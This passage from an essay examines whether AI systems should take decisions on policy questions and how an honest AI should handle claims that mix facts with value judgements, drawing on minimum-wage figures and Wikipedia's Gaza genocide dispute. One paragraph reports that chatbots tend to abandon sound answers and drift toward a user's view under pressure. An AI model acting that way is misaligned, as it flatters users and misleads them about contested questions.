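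The justices based this deference on an immigration statute and an earlier ruling, and never suggested that immigration judges are always right. If Congress gave an AI the same job under the same rule, it would have a mandate to apply the standard. But an applicant could then lose even if nine out of ten judges would have called the threats persecution, as long as the tenth judge's view was reasonable.

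This is already true of human judges, but they don't all make the same borderline calls. A single AI could apply one debatable reading of "persecution" to every applicant in the country. That would be more consistent, and fairer in one respect, because the result wouldn't depend on which judge an applicant got. But it would also come close to setting the standard, even though no one in Congress had voted for that reading. A sensible safeguard would be to publish the AI's reading as a proposed rule and let courts review it without deference.

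Lucy (2023) makes a more basic objection in *Algorithms and adjudication*. He argues that deciding hard cases requires judgement, and that using algorithms to make the law certain would replace adjudication with something else. Modern language models can write detailed reasons and compare precedents, which weakens the objection for routine cases. It still applies where precedents conflict and a judge has to take responsibility for extending the law.

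### Minimum wage rates and abortion

An AI could take over much of the Low Pay Commission's work. The Commission's mandate from ministers includes the factual work of estimating how employers would respond to each possible minimum wage rate. Recommending a rate also requires weighing higher pay for some workers against the risk that others lose their jobs. An AI could do this too, as long as ministers remained free to reject its recommendation. If Parliament made the AI's recommendations take effect automatically, ministers would first have to say how many lost jobs they would accept for a given rise in pay, because otherwise the AI would be making that trade-off itself.

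Suppose ministers said they would accept up to one lost job for every 50 workers who got a rise. The AI could then find the highest rate that met the limit, and Ben would know whom to vote against if he thought the limit was too high. But if the AI set the limit itself, he would be living under a trade-off that no elected person had chosen.

Abortion is a much harder case. An AI could estimate how a ban would affect the number of abortions or the number of women who die, and it might establish when a fetus can survive outside the womb. A law could authorize it to answer questions like these. But people who agreed on all the answers could still disagree about whether a fetus has the same right to life as a newborn, or whether the state may require a woman to continue a pregnancy.

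An AI that announced the correct answer to those questions would face all the objections above. Whichever side it took, many of the people who rejected its answer would have qualified points of view. If pluralists are right, the fetus's life and the woman's freedom might also both matter, with no common measure to decide between them.

Unelected judges have already ruled on disputes in which facts and values are intertwined. The US Supreme Court set a national standard on abortion in 1973 and withdrew it in 2022. The judges had a constitutional role and published their reasons, and later judges could reverse them. Even so, neither ruling ended the dispute, and critics of each said the Court had exceeded its authority. An AI would start with less authority than the Court had.

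A more troubling reply is that if the AI did know the answer, refusing to follow it could allow a serious wrong to fetuses or to women. Legitimacy isn't the only thing that matters, and a citizen who trusted the AI would have a strong reason to campaign for the law it recommended. But she would still have to persuade other people, and an AI that knew the answer should be able to help her by giving its reasons.

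### What the public and AI leaders say

A 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, which Lechterman cites, found that 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was above 75% in China, but only 40% in the United States and 31% in Britain. The survey came before ChatGPT, so respondents had little experience with the kind of system they were judging. Some may also have been expressing a low opinion of politicians.

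Support for replacing politicians also doesn't show which of the four powers people would give an AI. Someone might want an AI to estimate job losses but not to decide how many are acceptable. Even a large majority in a survey would show only that people might agree to an AI's authority, not that they have agreed to it.

Leaders of the AI industry argued in November 2026 about handing authority to superintelligent systems. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely do so. She also quoted earlier remarks by Amodei that "life-critical, safety-critical cases" should eventually go to AI, although he had said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. Supporters of a handover compared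 it to self-driving cars, arguing that it makes sense for people to drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer.

Rival executives objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

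Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He thought the Axios report had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused unnamed rivals of using slogans about human control without changing what they were building. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, agreed with this criticism, according to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026). Axios stood by its report, which had included Anthropic's statement that it trains its models not to undermine human oversight.

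The three leaders' public positions are closer than the argument suggests, since all of them say people should remain in charge of society. The argument from self-driving cars resembles Raz's, because its premise is that people should follow a system that serves their own aims better than they can. It works well for a passenger who wants to get home safely. Wang and Altman worry that many sensible handovers of this kind could add up to a larger handover that nobody chose.

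Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but some tasks include decisions about other people. A driverless car has to choose how cautiously to drive near a school, and more caution slows everyone behind it. A passenger can consent to the car's driving, but not on behalf of the children crossing the road. A legislature could set the acceptable level of risk and let the AI work out how fast to drive.

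## What honesty requires when a factual claim carries a value judgement

Even an AI with no authority over anyone has to decide how to answer a user who asks whether a higher minimum wage would hurt low-paid workers. A bare yes or no depends on a judgement about what counts as hurt. The AI could avoid the word "hurt" by listing job figures, but that may not answer the question. The ban on negligent falsehoods gives little guidance, partly because it isn't obvious that a value judgement can be false.

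### Whether value claims can be true

Philosophers disagree about whether "low pay is unfair" can be true in the way that "the warehouse pays $11 an hour" can. Evans and colleagues avoid taking a side by adopting a minimal view of truth, on which "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Likewise, "low pay is unfair" is true if and only if low pay is unfair. This lets a truthfulness standard cover value claims, but it doesn't help an evaluator determine which are true.

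If value claims can be true or false, an AI that calls low pay unfair without qualification may be committing a negligent falsehood, and evaluators have no agreed way to check. Some philosophers, following J. L. Mackie, think that moral claims are meant to describe moral facts but that no such facts exist, so every claim that something is wrong is false. If they are right, a truthful AI could never say that torture is wrong. Most developers would rather stop applying the truthfulness standard to moral claims than accept that.

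If value claims only express attitudes and are neither true nor false, the strict definition of truthfulness, on which an AI states only what is true, would forbid all of them. The working standard forbids only falsehoods, so it would allow any value claim, including that the minimum wage is theft or that people who oppose it are heartless. Simon Blackburn and others who hold a similar view reply that people can still call a moral claim true, but that doing so mostly endorses the attitude behind it. On that account, an evaluator who checked an AI's value claims would be deciding whether to share the AI's values.

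Whichever theory is right, an AI can at least make sure nobody mistakes its value judgement for a finding. Evans and colleagues include this in what they call broad truthfulness, which covers being clear, being open about the limits of one's knowledge and not using true statements to mislead. They thought broad truthfulness was too vague to enforce, but they proposed rules for contested claims and ambiguous sentences, two forms that value judgements often take in political disputes.

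### Contested claims and hedges

When evaluators can't settle a question, Evans and colleagues would let an AI take either side as long as it doesn't sound too sure. For example, the AI could not say "Having a high minimum wage does not reduce employment", but it could say that minimum wages don't seem to reduce employment much in most places, and that many people read the evidence differently. It could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, if it added that almost every scientist disagrees. The rule is this permissive because a consensus can be wrong, and somebody has to be free to challenge it.

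A cautious statement encourages the listener to check other sources, and a probability near the middle doesn't always do that. Someone who says that God is exactly 72% likely to exist is making a very confident claim, since it implies that they have weighed all the evidence and that nobody needs to look further.

AI systems might surround every sentence with caveats, which people would ignore as they ignore terms of service, though Evans and colleagues expect users to prefer systems that use fewer. A skilled deceiver could also hedge and still persuade people. Evans and colleagues suggest that a truthfulness standard could require an AI to state the consensus view whenever it disagrees with that view.

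A hedge such as "probably" suits a forecast about jobs, but it misleads when the disagreement is about values. Suppose an AI knows that a minimum wage increase would give 95 of every 100 low-paid workers another $20 a week and put the other five out of work. If it says that the increase would "probably" hurt the low-paid, a user will think that better evidence could remove the doubt. But the AI already knows what the increase would do. The doubt is about how to weigh five lost jobs against 95 small pay rises, and the AI should say so.

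In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) use "scoping" to mean marking a view as one of several reasonable ones. They base it on the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers shouldn't say what they lack adequate evidence for. In their view, someone who asserts a contested value without scoping it misrepresents how much they are in a position to know. This seems right for the minimum wage, but it would be silly for an AI to call torturing a cat cruel and then add that opinions differ.

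### Sentences that people read in two ways

"Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" means tallest and false if it means largest in volume. Evans and colleagues suggest scoring each reading for accuracy from 0 to 1, then averaging the scores, with more weight on the readings that listeners are more likely to adopt. If a share w of the audience adopts the first of two readings, then

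score = w × (accuracy of the first reading) + (1 − w) × (accuracy of the second).

The sentence "the increase would hurt the low-paid" could mean that some low-paid workers would lose their jobs, or that the low-paid as a group would lose income. Suppose the first reading scores 0.9 on the evidence and the second scores 0.3. If 60% of an audience adopt the first reading and the rest adopt the second, the sentence scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. If only 40% adopt the first, it scores 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54. With a pass mark of 0.6, the AI may say the sentence to the first audience but not to the second.

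It makes sense to consider the audience when judging whether a statement is honest, because the aim is to stop people from being deceived, and that depends on how they understand the statement. A doctor can tell a colleague that a test was "positive" but may need other words for a worried patient.

However, people may interpret a word like "hurt" according to their politics. Employers might think first of jobs, and union members of total pay. The AI could then tell employers that the increase would hurt the low-paid and avoid saying so to union members, without breaking the rule in either conversation. Even in the audience where the sentence passes on average, it misleads the 40% of listeners who take it to mean a claim that scores only 0.3.

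A stricter rule would use the lowest score among the readings that a fair share of listeners adopt, say one in ten. The sentence would then score 0.3 with both audiences and fail. This rule would be too demanding for small talk, but on a political question the AI can satisfy it with a few extra words. "Some low-paid workers would lose their jobs" scores 0.9 with both employers and union members. The rule also protects users from the silent choice of meaning that Gur-Arieh and her co-authors call ambiguity collapse.

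The averaging rule also has a problem when people disagree about what a word ought to mean. It gives the most weight to the most popular reading, so whether the AI may say that the low-paid would be hurt depends largely on what the majority counts as hurt. A reading's popularity is good evidence of how people will understand a sentence, but it doesn't show that the minority has the wrong idea of hurt.

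### Seven ways to answer

An AI can avoid these problems in several ways. The table applies them to a user's question about whether the invented increase would hurt the low-paid. That increase gives 95 workers a small rise, puts five out of work and leaves the group better off overall.

| Norm | What the AI might say | How it could mislead | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | "I don't discuss political questions." | It suggests that nobody knows the facts | Very low |
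| Restate neutrally | "Five in 100 would lose their jobs, and the rest would gain $20 a week." | The choice and order of facts can favour one side | High for users who can draw their own conclusion |
| Attribute the judgement | "Employers say it would. Unions say it wouldn't." | A weak claim can borrow its source's prestige, and a settled fact can look like an opinion | Shows who disagrees, but not why |
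| State the value premise | "Judged by the group's total pay, it wouldn't." | One premise can look like the natural one | High for users who share the premise |
| Answer conditionally | "If 'hurt' means fewer jobs, yes. If it means less pay in total, no." | It can leave out a meaning that matters | High |
| Report several results | Figures for jobs, hours, total pay and poverty | A long list can bury the important figure | High for specialists, low for people in a hurry |
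| Give a flagged verdict | "I think it would, because losing a job is so much worse than missing a small rise. That's a value judgement." | Users may remember the verdict and forget the flag | High for users who want advice |

All of these answers could avoid false statements, so accuracy alone isn't enough to choose between them. Attribution is the easiest to abuse, because "unions say it wouldn't" is true as long as unions said it, even if they were wrong. Figdor (2023) explains in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* that reporters attribute a claim to a scientific body to tell readers where it came from, not to express doubt. Readers may not know this. A teacher who told a class that humans evolved "according to evolutionary biologists" could make the matter sound unsettled.

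The conditional answer gives the user the most information in the fewest words. If the AI picks odd meanings, though, the answer can be true but useless, as "if 'hurt' means any change in working hours, then yes" could be. The AI should stick to meanings that the user or one of the parties might have in mind, and ask when it can't tell. It can skip the conditions when every reasonable meaning gives the same answer.

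Many people want a friend to give a verdict and flag it as a value judgement, and refusing can seem evasive. But a popular chatbot that did this would push millions of people in the same direction, far more than a friend could influence. Flagging the judgement also may not help much, since in the experiments on thick words, a speaker who insisted on using a negative word neutrally failed to convince many people.

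Users can also pressure an AI into abandoning a good answer. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that training on human ratings teaches chatbots to agree with whoever is talking to them. If Ben keeps insisting that only job losses count, the AI may drop the half of its answer about total pay, and then drop the other half when Ana complains. An AI should change its answer when a user offers new evidence or a new argument, but not because the user is annoyed. Two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, tended to move towards the user's view on contested values in a small test, and their revisions scored poorly for giving reasons.

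### An answer to the minimum wage question

Suppose someone in Britain asks whether raising the minimum wage to 70% of median pay would hurt the low-paid. An AI could combine a neutral restatement with a conditional answer, using the Low Pay Commission's figures:

> It would raise hourly pay for many low-paid workers, but some of them would probably lose their jobs. On the Low Pay Commission's figures, there might be 50,000 to 67,000 fewer jobs by 2029 than if the minimum stayed at two-thirds of median pay. This is uncertain, and other estimates the Commission considered imply anything from about 210,000 more jobs to about 320,000 fewer. The change would probably hurt low-paid workers if "hurt" means that some would lose work, but probably not if it means that they would earn less in total. People who accept these figures still disagree about whether the pay rises are worth the lost jobs,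 because they disagree about how much worse it is to lose a job than to miss a rise.

The answer uses "probably" only for doubts about facts and "if" only for differences in meaning, so a user can see which doubts more research might remove.

The claim about total pay holds for all four of the Commission's estimates of how employers respond. The most pessimistic estimate is an elasticity of −0.72, which means that a 10% rise in wages would eliminate 7.2% of the affected jobs. Total pay would still rise by about 2% (1.10 × 0.928 ≈ 1.02), assuming that hours stay the same and that the lost jobs paid about the average. A 10% rise in wages would reduce total pay only if the elasticity were below about −0.91.

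The answer still contains choices that someone could dispute. It leads with the Commission's preferred estimate, which Ben might not accept. It leaves out poverty and workers who keep their jobs but have to work harder. A news alert would need something shorter, like "a higher minimum wage would raise pay for many and probably cost some workers their jobs", which is still better than "yes" or "no".

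### The case against openness

So far, it has seemed obvious that an AI should be open about its value judgements. Stephen John, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, argues that scientists have no basic duty to be sincere, open, transparent or honest, and that insisting on such a duty can be dangerous. Figdor's account of his argument suggests these steps:

1. Non-experts learn from scientists by assuming that scientific institutions work well enough to assert only what meets scientific standards.
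2. They also have to accept that those standards are good ones.
3. Many people have false beliefs about what science looks like when it works well.
4. When openness shows them how scientists really behave, they wrongly conclude that the institutions are failing.
5. So openness can lead people to reject claims that they ought to accept.

For example, a new theory often needs stubborn defenders until someone can gather enough evidence to test it. Members of the public who think a good scientist drops a theory as soon as the evidence turns against it may see only dogmatism if they read the defenders' private emails. John's main case is climate science, where opponents of climate policy can exploit such misunderstandings.

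He similarly argues that politicians may treat an honest range of forecasts as a sign of incompetence and do nothing, whereas a falsely precise number would give them a roughly correct belief about the danger. In his example, a shepherd sees one wolf and shouts that there is a pack. The villagers come running because they now believe, correctly, that the sheep are in danger.

John would forbid scientists from "wishful speaking", which means serving some other end by presenting claims that aren't well established. His *Scientific deceit* (2018) develops the idea through a case of "ghost-managed" drug research.

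His argument is a problem for an AI that discloses a value premise. Suppose Ben believes that good economics contains no value judgements. If the AI tells him that its estimate depends partly on how bad it would be to raise a false alarm about jobs, he may reject the best estimate available. He would then have a less accurate view of jobs because of the disclosure, even though everything the AI said was true.

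Several philosophers object that John's position fails to treat people as adults. Moore (2018) compares it to the attitude of doctors in a 1961 survey, 90% of whom said they would choose not to tell patients about a cancer diagnosis. Moore thinks experts' distrust of the public matters at least as much as the public's distrust of experts. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects John's view as paternalistic.

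Figdor also disputes the diagnosis. She thinks trust in science is fragile mainly because scientists now compete for attention with television channels, companies and social media, not because people misunderstand scientific method. Journalists, who have never had scientists' prestige, try to earn trust by naming their sources and explaining how they checked a story. She also finds John's position inconsistent. He objects to wishful speaking because it manipulates people's beliefs for some other purpose, but the shepherd who shouts about a pack of wolves does that too.

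Her objection about the wolves is convincing, and a truthful AI couldn't copy the shepherd anyway, because there is no pack and saying there was one would be a lie. The lie would also undermine the follow-up questions that are supposed to make such an AI trustworthy, because if a villager asked how many wolves there were, the AI would have to confess or lie again.

Whether openness earns trust is less clear. According to *Lying increases trust in science*, openness raises trust when the news is good and lowers it when the news is bad. The paper concludes that the remedy is to teach people that science is fallible. *Trust in scientific expertise and the varying demands of value transparency* adds that "transparency" has several senses, each of which can backfire differently. For instance, an AI could publish its data without explaining which value judgements influenced its estimate.

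John's argument is more persuasive about what an AI should volunteer than about what it may say. People don't need an explanation of borderline payroll records before they hear an estimate of job losses. But if Ben reacts badly to a value premise, an AI, unlike a press release, can explain that every such estimate needs one and show him how a different premise would change the result. He may still reject the estimate, but for a better reason than a misunderstanding of how economics works.

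### When scientists disclose their values

Two groups of researchers have tested how people react when a scientist mentions values. In *Values in environmental research* (2017), Elliott, McCright and colleagues showed 494 Americans a slide by a fictional scientist about bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in plastics that may harm health. The scientist concluded either that BPA harms people or that it doesn't. In some versions, the scientist also said that economic growth or public health should be a top national priority, and in others the scientist mentioned no values.

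On a seven-point scale, trust was 0.89 points lower when the scientist favoured growth than when the slide mentioned no values, and 0.46 lower when the scientist favoured public health. Trust fell most, by 1.64 points, among people who cared more about public health and saw a pro-growth scientist declare BPA harmless. Trust often didn't fall when the conclusion went against the scientist's values. For example, people who favoured growth trusted a pro-growth scientist who found BPA harmful about as much as one who mentioned no values.

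In a second experiment with 482 people, the scientist recommended a policy instead of assessing the evidence. Disclosing a preference for growth still reduced trust, by 1.05 points, but disclosing a preference for public health made no significant difference. Disclosure didn't significantly raise trust in any group in either experiment, even among people who shared the scientist's values.

In *Values disclosures and trust in science*, Hicks and Lobato (2022) repeated the first experiment with 988 people and a standard questionnaire on how trustworthy experts seem. They also reanalysed the earlier data with their own method. The table gives the change in the scientist's rating, in points on a seven-point scale, with 95% confidence intervals.

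| | 2017 data, reanalysed | 2022 replication |
|---|---|---|
| The scientist discloses a value | −0.52 (−0.78 to −0.26) | −0.12 (−0.28 to 0.04) |
| The scientist finds BPA harmless | −1.1 (−1.3 to −0.82) | −1.0 (−1.1 to −0.84) |

The penalty for disclosure had almost disappeared, and what remained could easily be chance. Hicks and Lobato suggest that people had got used to scientists talking about public health during the pandemic. The two experiments also recruited people through different websites.

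However, the average may hide opposite effects of the two values. In the replication, participants rated scientists who favoured public health about 5.3, those who favoured growth about 4.6, and those who disclosed nothing about 5.05. Participants seem to have cared more about which values the scientist had than about whether the scientist had any. Hicks and Lobato found no evidence that sharing the scientist's values affected participants' ratings.

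In both experiments, the scientist's conclusion had a larger effect than disclosure. People may have found a warning more credible than reassurance, whatever the evidence behind it. Some users might therefore trust an AI less when it reports few job losses.

Neither experiment gives much support to John's fear or to the hope that openness earns trust. Both samples were American and leaned liberal, and BPA is a much less heated subject than immigration or the minimum wage. The slides also disclosed a general political priority but not how it had affected the research. An AI could make a more specific and useful disclosure, such as "this figure leaves out people who have stopped looking for work", but neither experiment tested one like that.

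### Rules for chatbots and an encyclopedia

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, found that European Union law contains few general duties to tell the truth, and that most existing duties cover particular professions or public bodies. They propose a new duty on AI companies to reduce "careless speech", meaning plausible and confident answers that contain subtle errors, oversimplifications or bias. A value judgement that isn't labelled as one could fit that description. They also want models to draw on a wider range of sources, because a model tends to repeat whatever appears most often in its training text, whether or not it is true.

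The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 tells them to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". It forbids white lies and deliberately creating false impressions through selective framing or technically true statements. On political questions, Claude should by default give balanced information, prefer neutral words to loaded ones and keep its opinions to itself. This reticence applies when informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some users won't like it.

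The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to take an objective point of view. They should describe the significant positions on a disputed topic fairly and give each as much detail as its support warrants, to avoid false balance. They may not mislead users by leaving out important information. On most moral questions, they should explain the different views without choosing one, but clearly condemn serious violations of human rights. In one example, a user asks whether human rights violations exist in North Korea and demands a yes or no. The recommended answer is "Yes", although the word "violation" both describes and condemns.

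Wikipedia's volunteers have long been writing rules for this problem. The site's style manual advises editors to avoid value-laden labels such as "cult", "racist" and "terrorist" unless reliable sources widely use them, and in that case to say in the text who does. Its neutrality policy tells editors not to state seriously contested claims as facts or present uncontested facts as somebody's opinion.

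These rules would lead to similar answers about whether warehouse jobs are exploitative. Wikipedia would attribute the word to someone, Claude would probably look for a more neutral one, and OpenAI's models would describe the main views. The rules are less helpful when the value judgement is in the choice of measure. No list of loaded words is likely to include "poverty", so an editor or a chatbot could write that poverty had doubled without noticing that another poverty line showed no change. The conditional answer works better here because it requires the writer to state which line they used.

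OpenAI's rule about support also needs to specify whose support counts. If most labour economists accept an estimate of job losses, that is a good reason to give it more space. A poll showing that most of them favour the increase would be a much weaker reason to give more space to the view that it is fair. A model that doesn't separate these two kinds of support could present economists' political opinions as expertise.

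### "Genocide" in Wikipedia's own voice

In July 2024, Wikipedia's editors changed the title of an article about allegations of genocide in Gaza to "Gaza genocide". By the autumn of 2025, its opening sentence stated in Wikipedia's own voice that Israel was carrying out a genocide there. In November, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales wrote on the article's discussion page that this broke the neutrality policy because the claim was highly contested. He suggested opening the article by saying that governments, organisations and legal bodies had described Israel's actions as genocide or rejected that description.

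Many editors disagreed with Wales, saying that Wikipedia gives more weight to scholarship than to government statements, that they had reviewed the academic sources at length, and that treating political denials as equal to research would create a false balance. Those who agreed with Wales thought the selection of sources was itself one-sided, and that an encyclopedia shouldn't state a conclusion on such a serious charge while experts and governments still disputed it.

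The 1948 Genocide Convention defines genocide as certain acts, such as killing, committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. People who apply the word to Gaza include Amnesty International, many genocide scholars and a commission of inquiry set up by the UN Human Rights Council. They infer intent from the scale of the killing and destruction, restrictions on food and aid, and statements by Israeli officials. The Israeli and American governments are among those who reject the word, along with some scholars and lawyers. They argue that Israel was fighting Hamas after the attack of 7 October 2023, that Hamas operated among civilians, and that Israel's evacuation warnings and the aid it let in are evidence against an intent to destroy a people. They read the officials' statements as referring to Hamas.

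Whether leaders intended to destroy a group is a question of fact, even if a very hard one, so an AI that called the dispute simply a matter of opinion would mislead its user. The two sides may also require different amounts of evidence. In earlier cases, the International Court of Justice has inferred genocidal intent from a pattern of conduct only where no other inference was reasonable, while a historian may accept the most probable conclusion. South Africa brought a case against Israel in December 2023, and the court had not issued a final judgment when Wales wrote his comment.

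Wikipedia's rules can support either opening sentence. Editors should attribute the charge if it is seriously contested, but if the scholarship has settled it, attribution would make a fact look like an opinion, as it would if the article on the Holocaust said only that many historians consider it a genocide. The rules don't specify whether governments' objections are enough to make a claim seriously contested, which was much of what the editors were arguing about. The neutrality policy uses genocide as an example: editors should not write that genocide is evil but should report who has said so. This keeps explicit condemnation out of the article, but most readers will still take the word "genocide" as a condemnation.

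The companies' rules raise the same difficulty, because a model has to decide whether the disagreement is among informed people or mainly among governments with interests at stake, and each side will dispute its answer. The AI could still help a user who asks "Is it genocide?" a good deal without giving a verdict. It could state the legal definition, say who has reached which conclusion and on what evidence, explain that the main dispute is about intent, and say whether any court has ruled. Some users will see this as cowardice about an obvious crime, and others will think it lends respectability to a false accusation, but the AI can let both check every statement it made.
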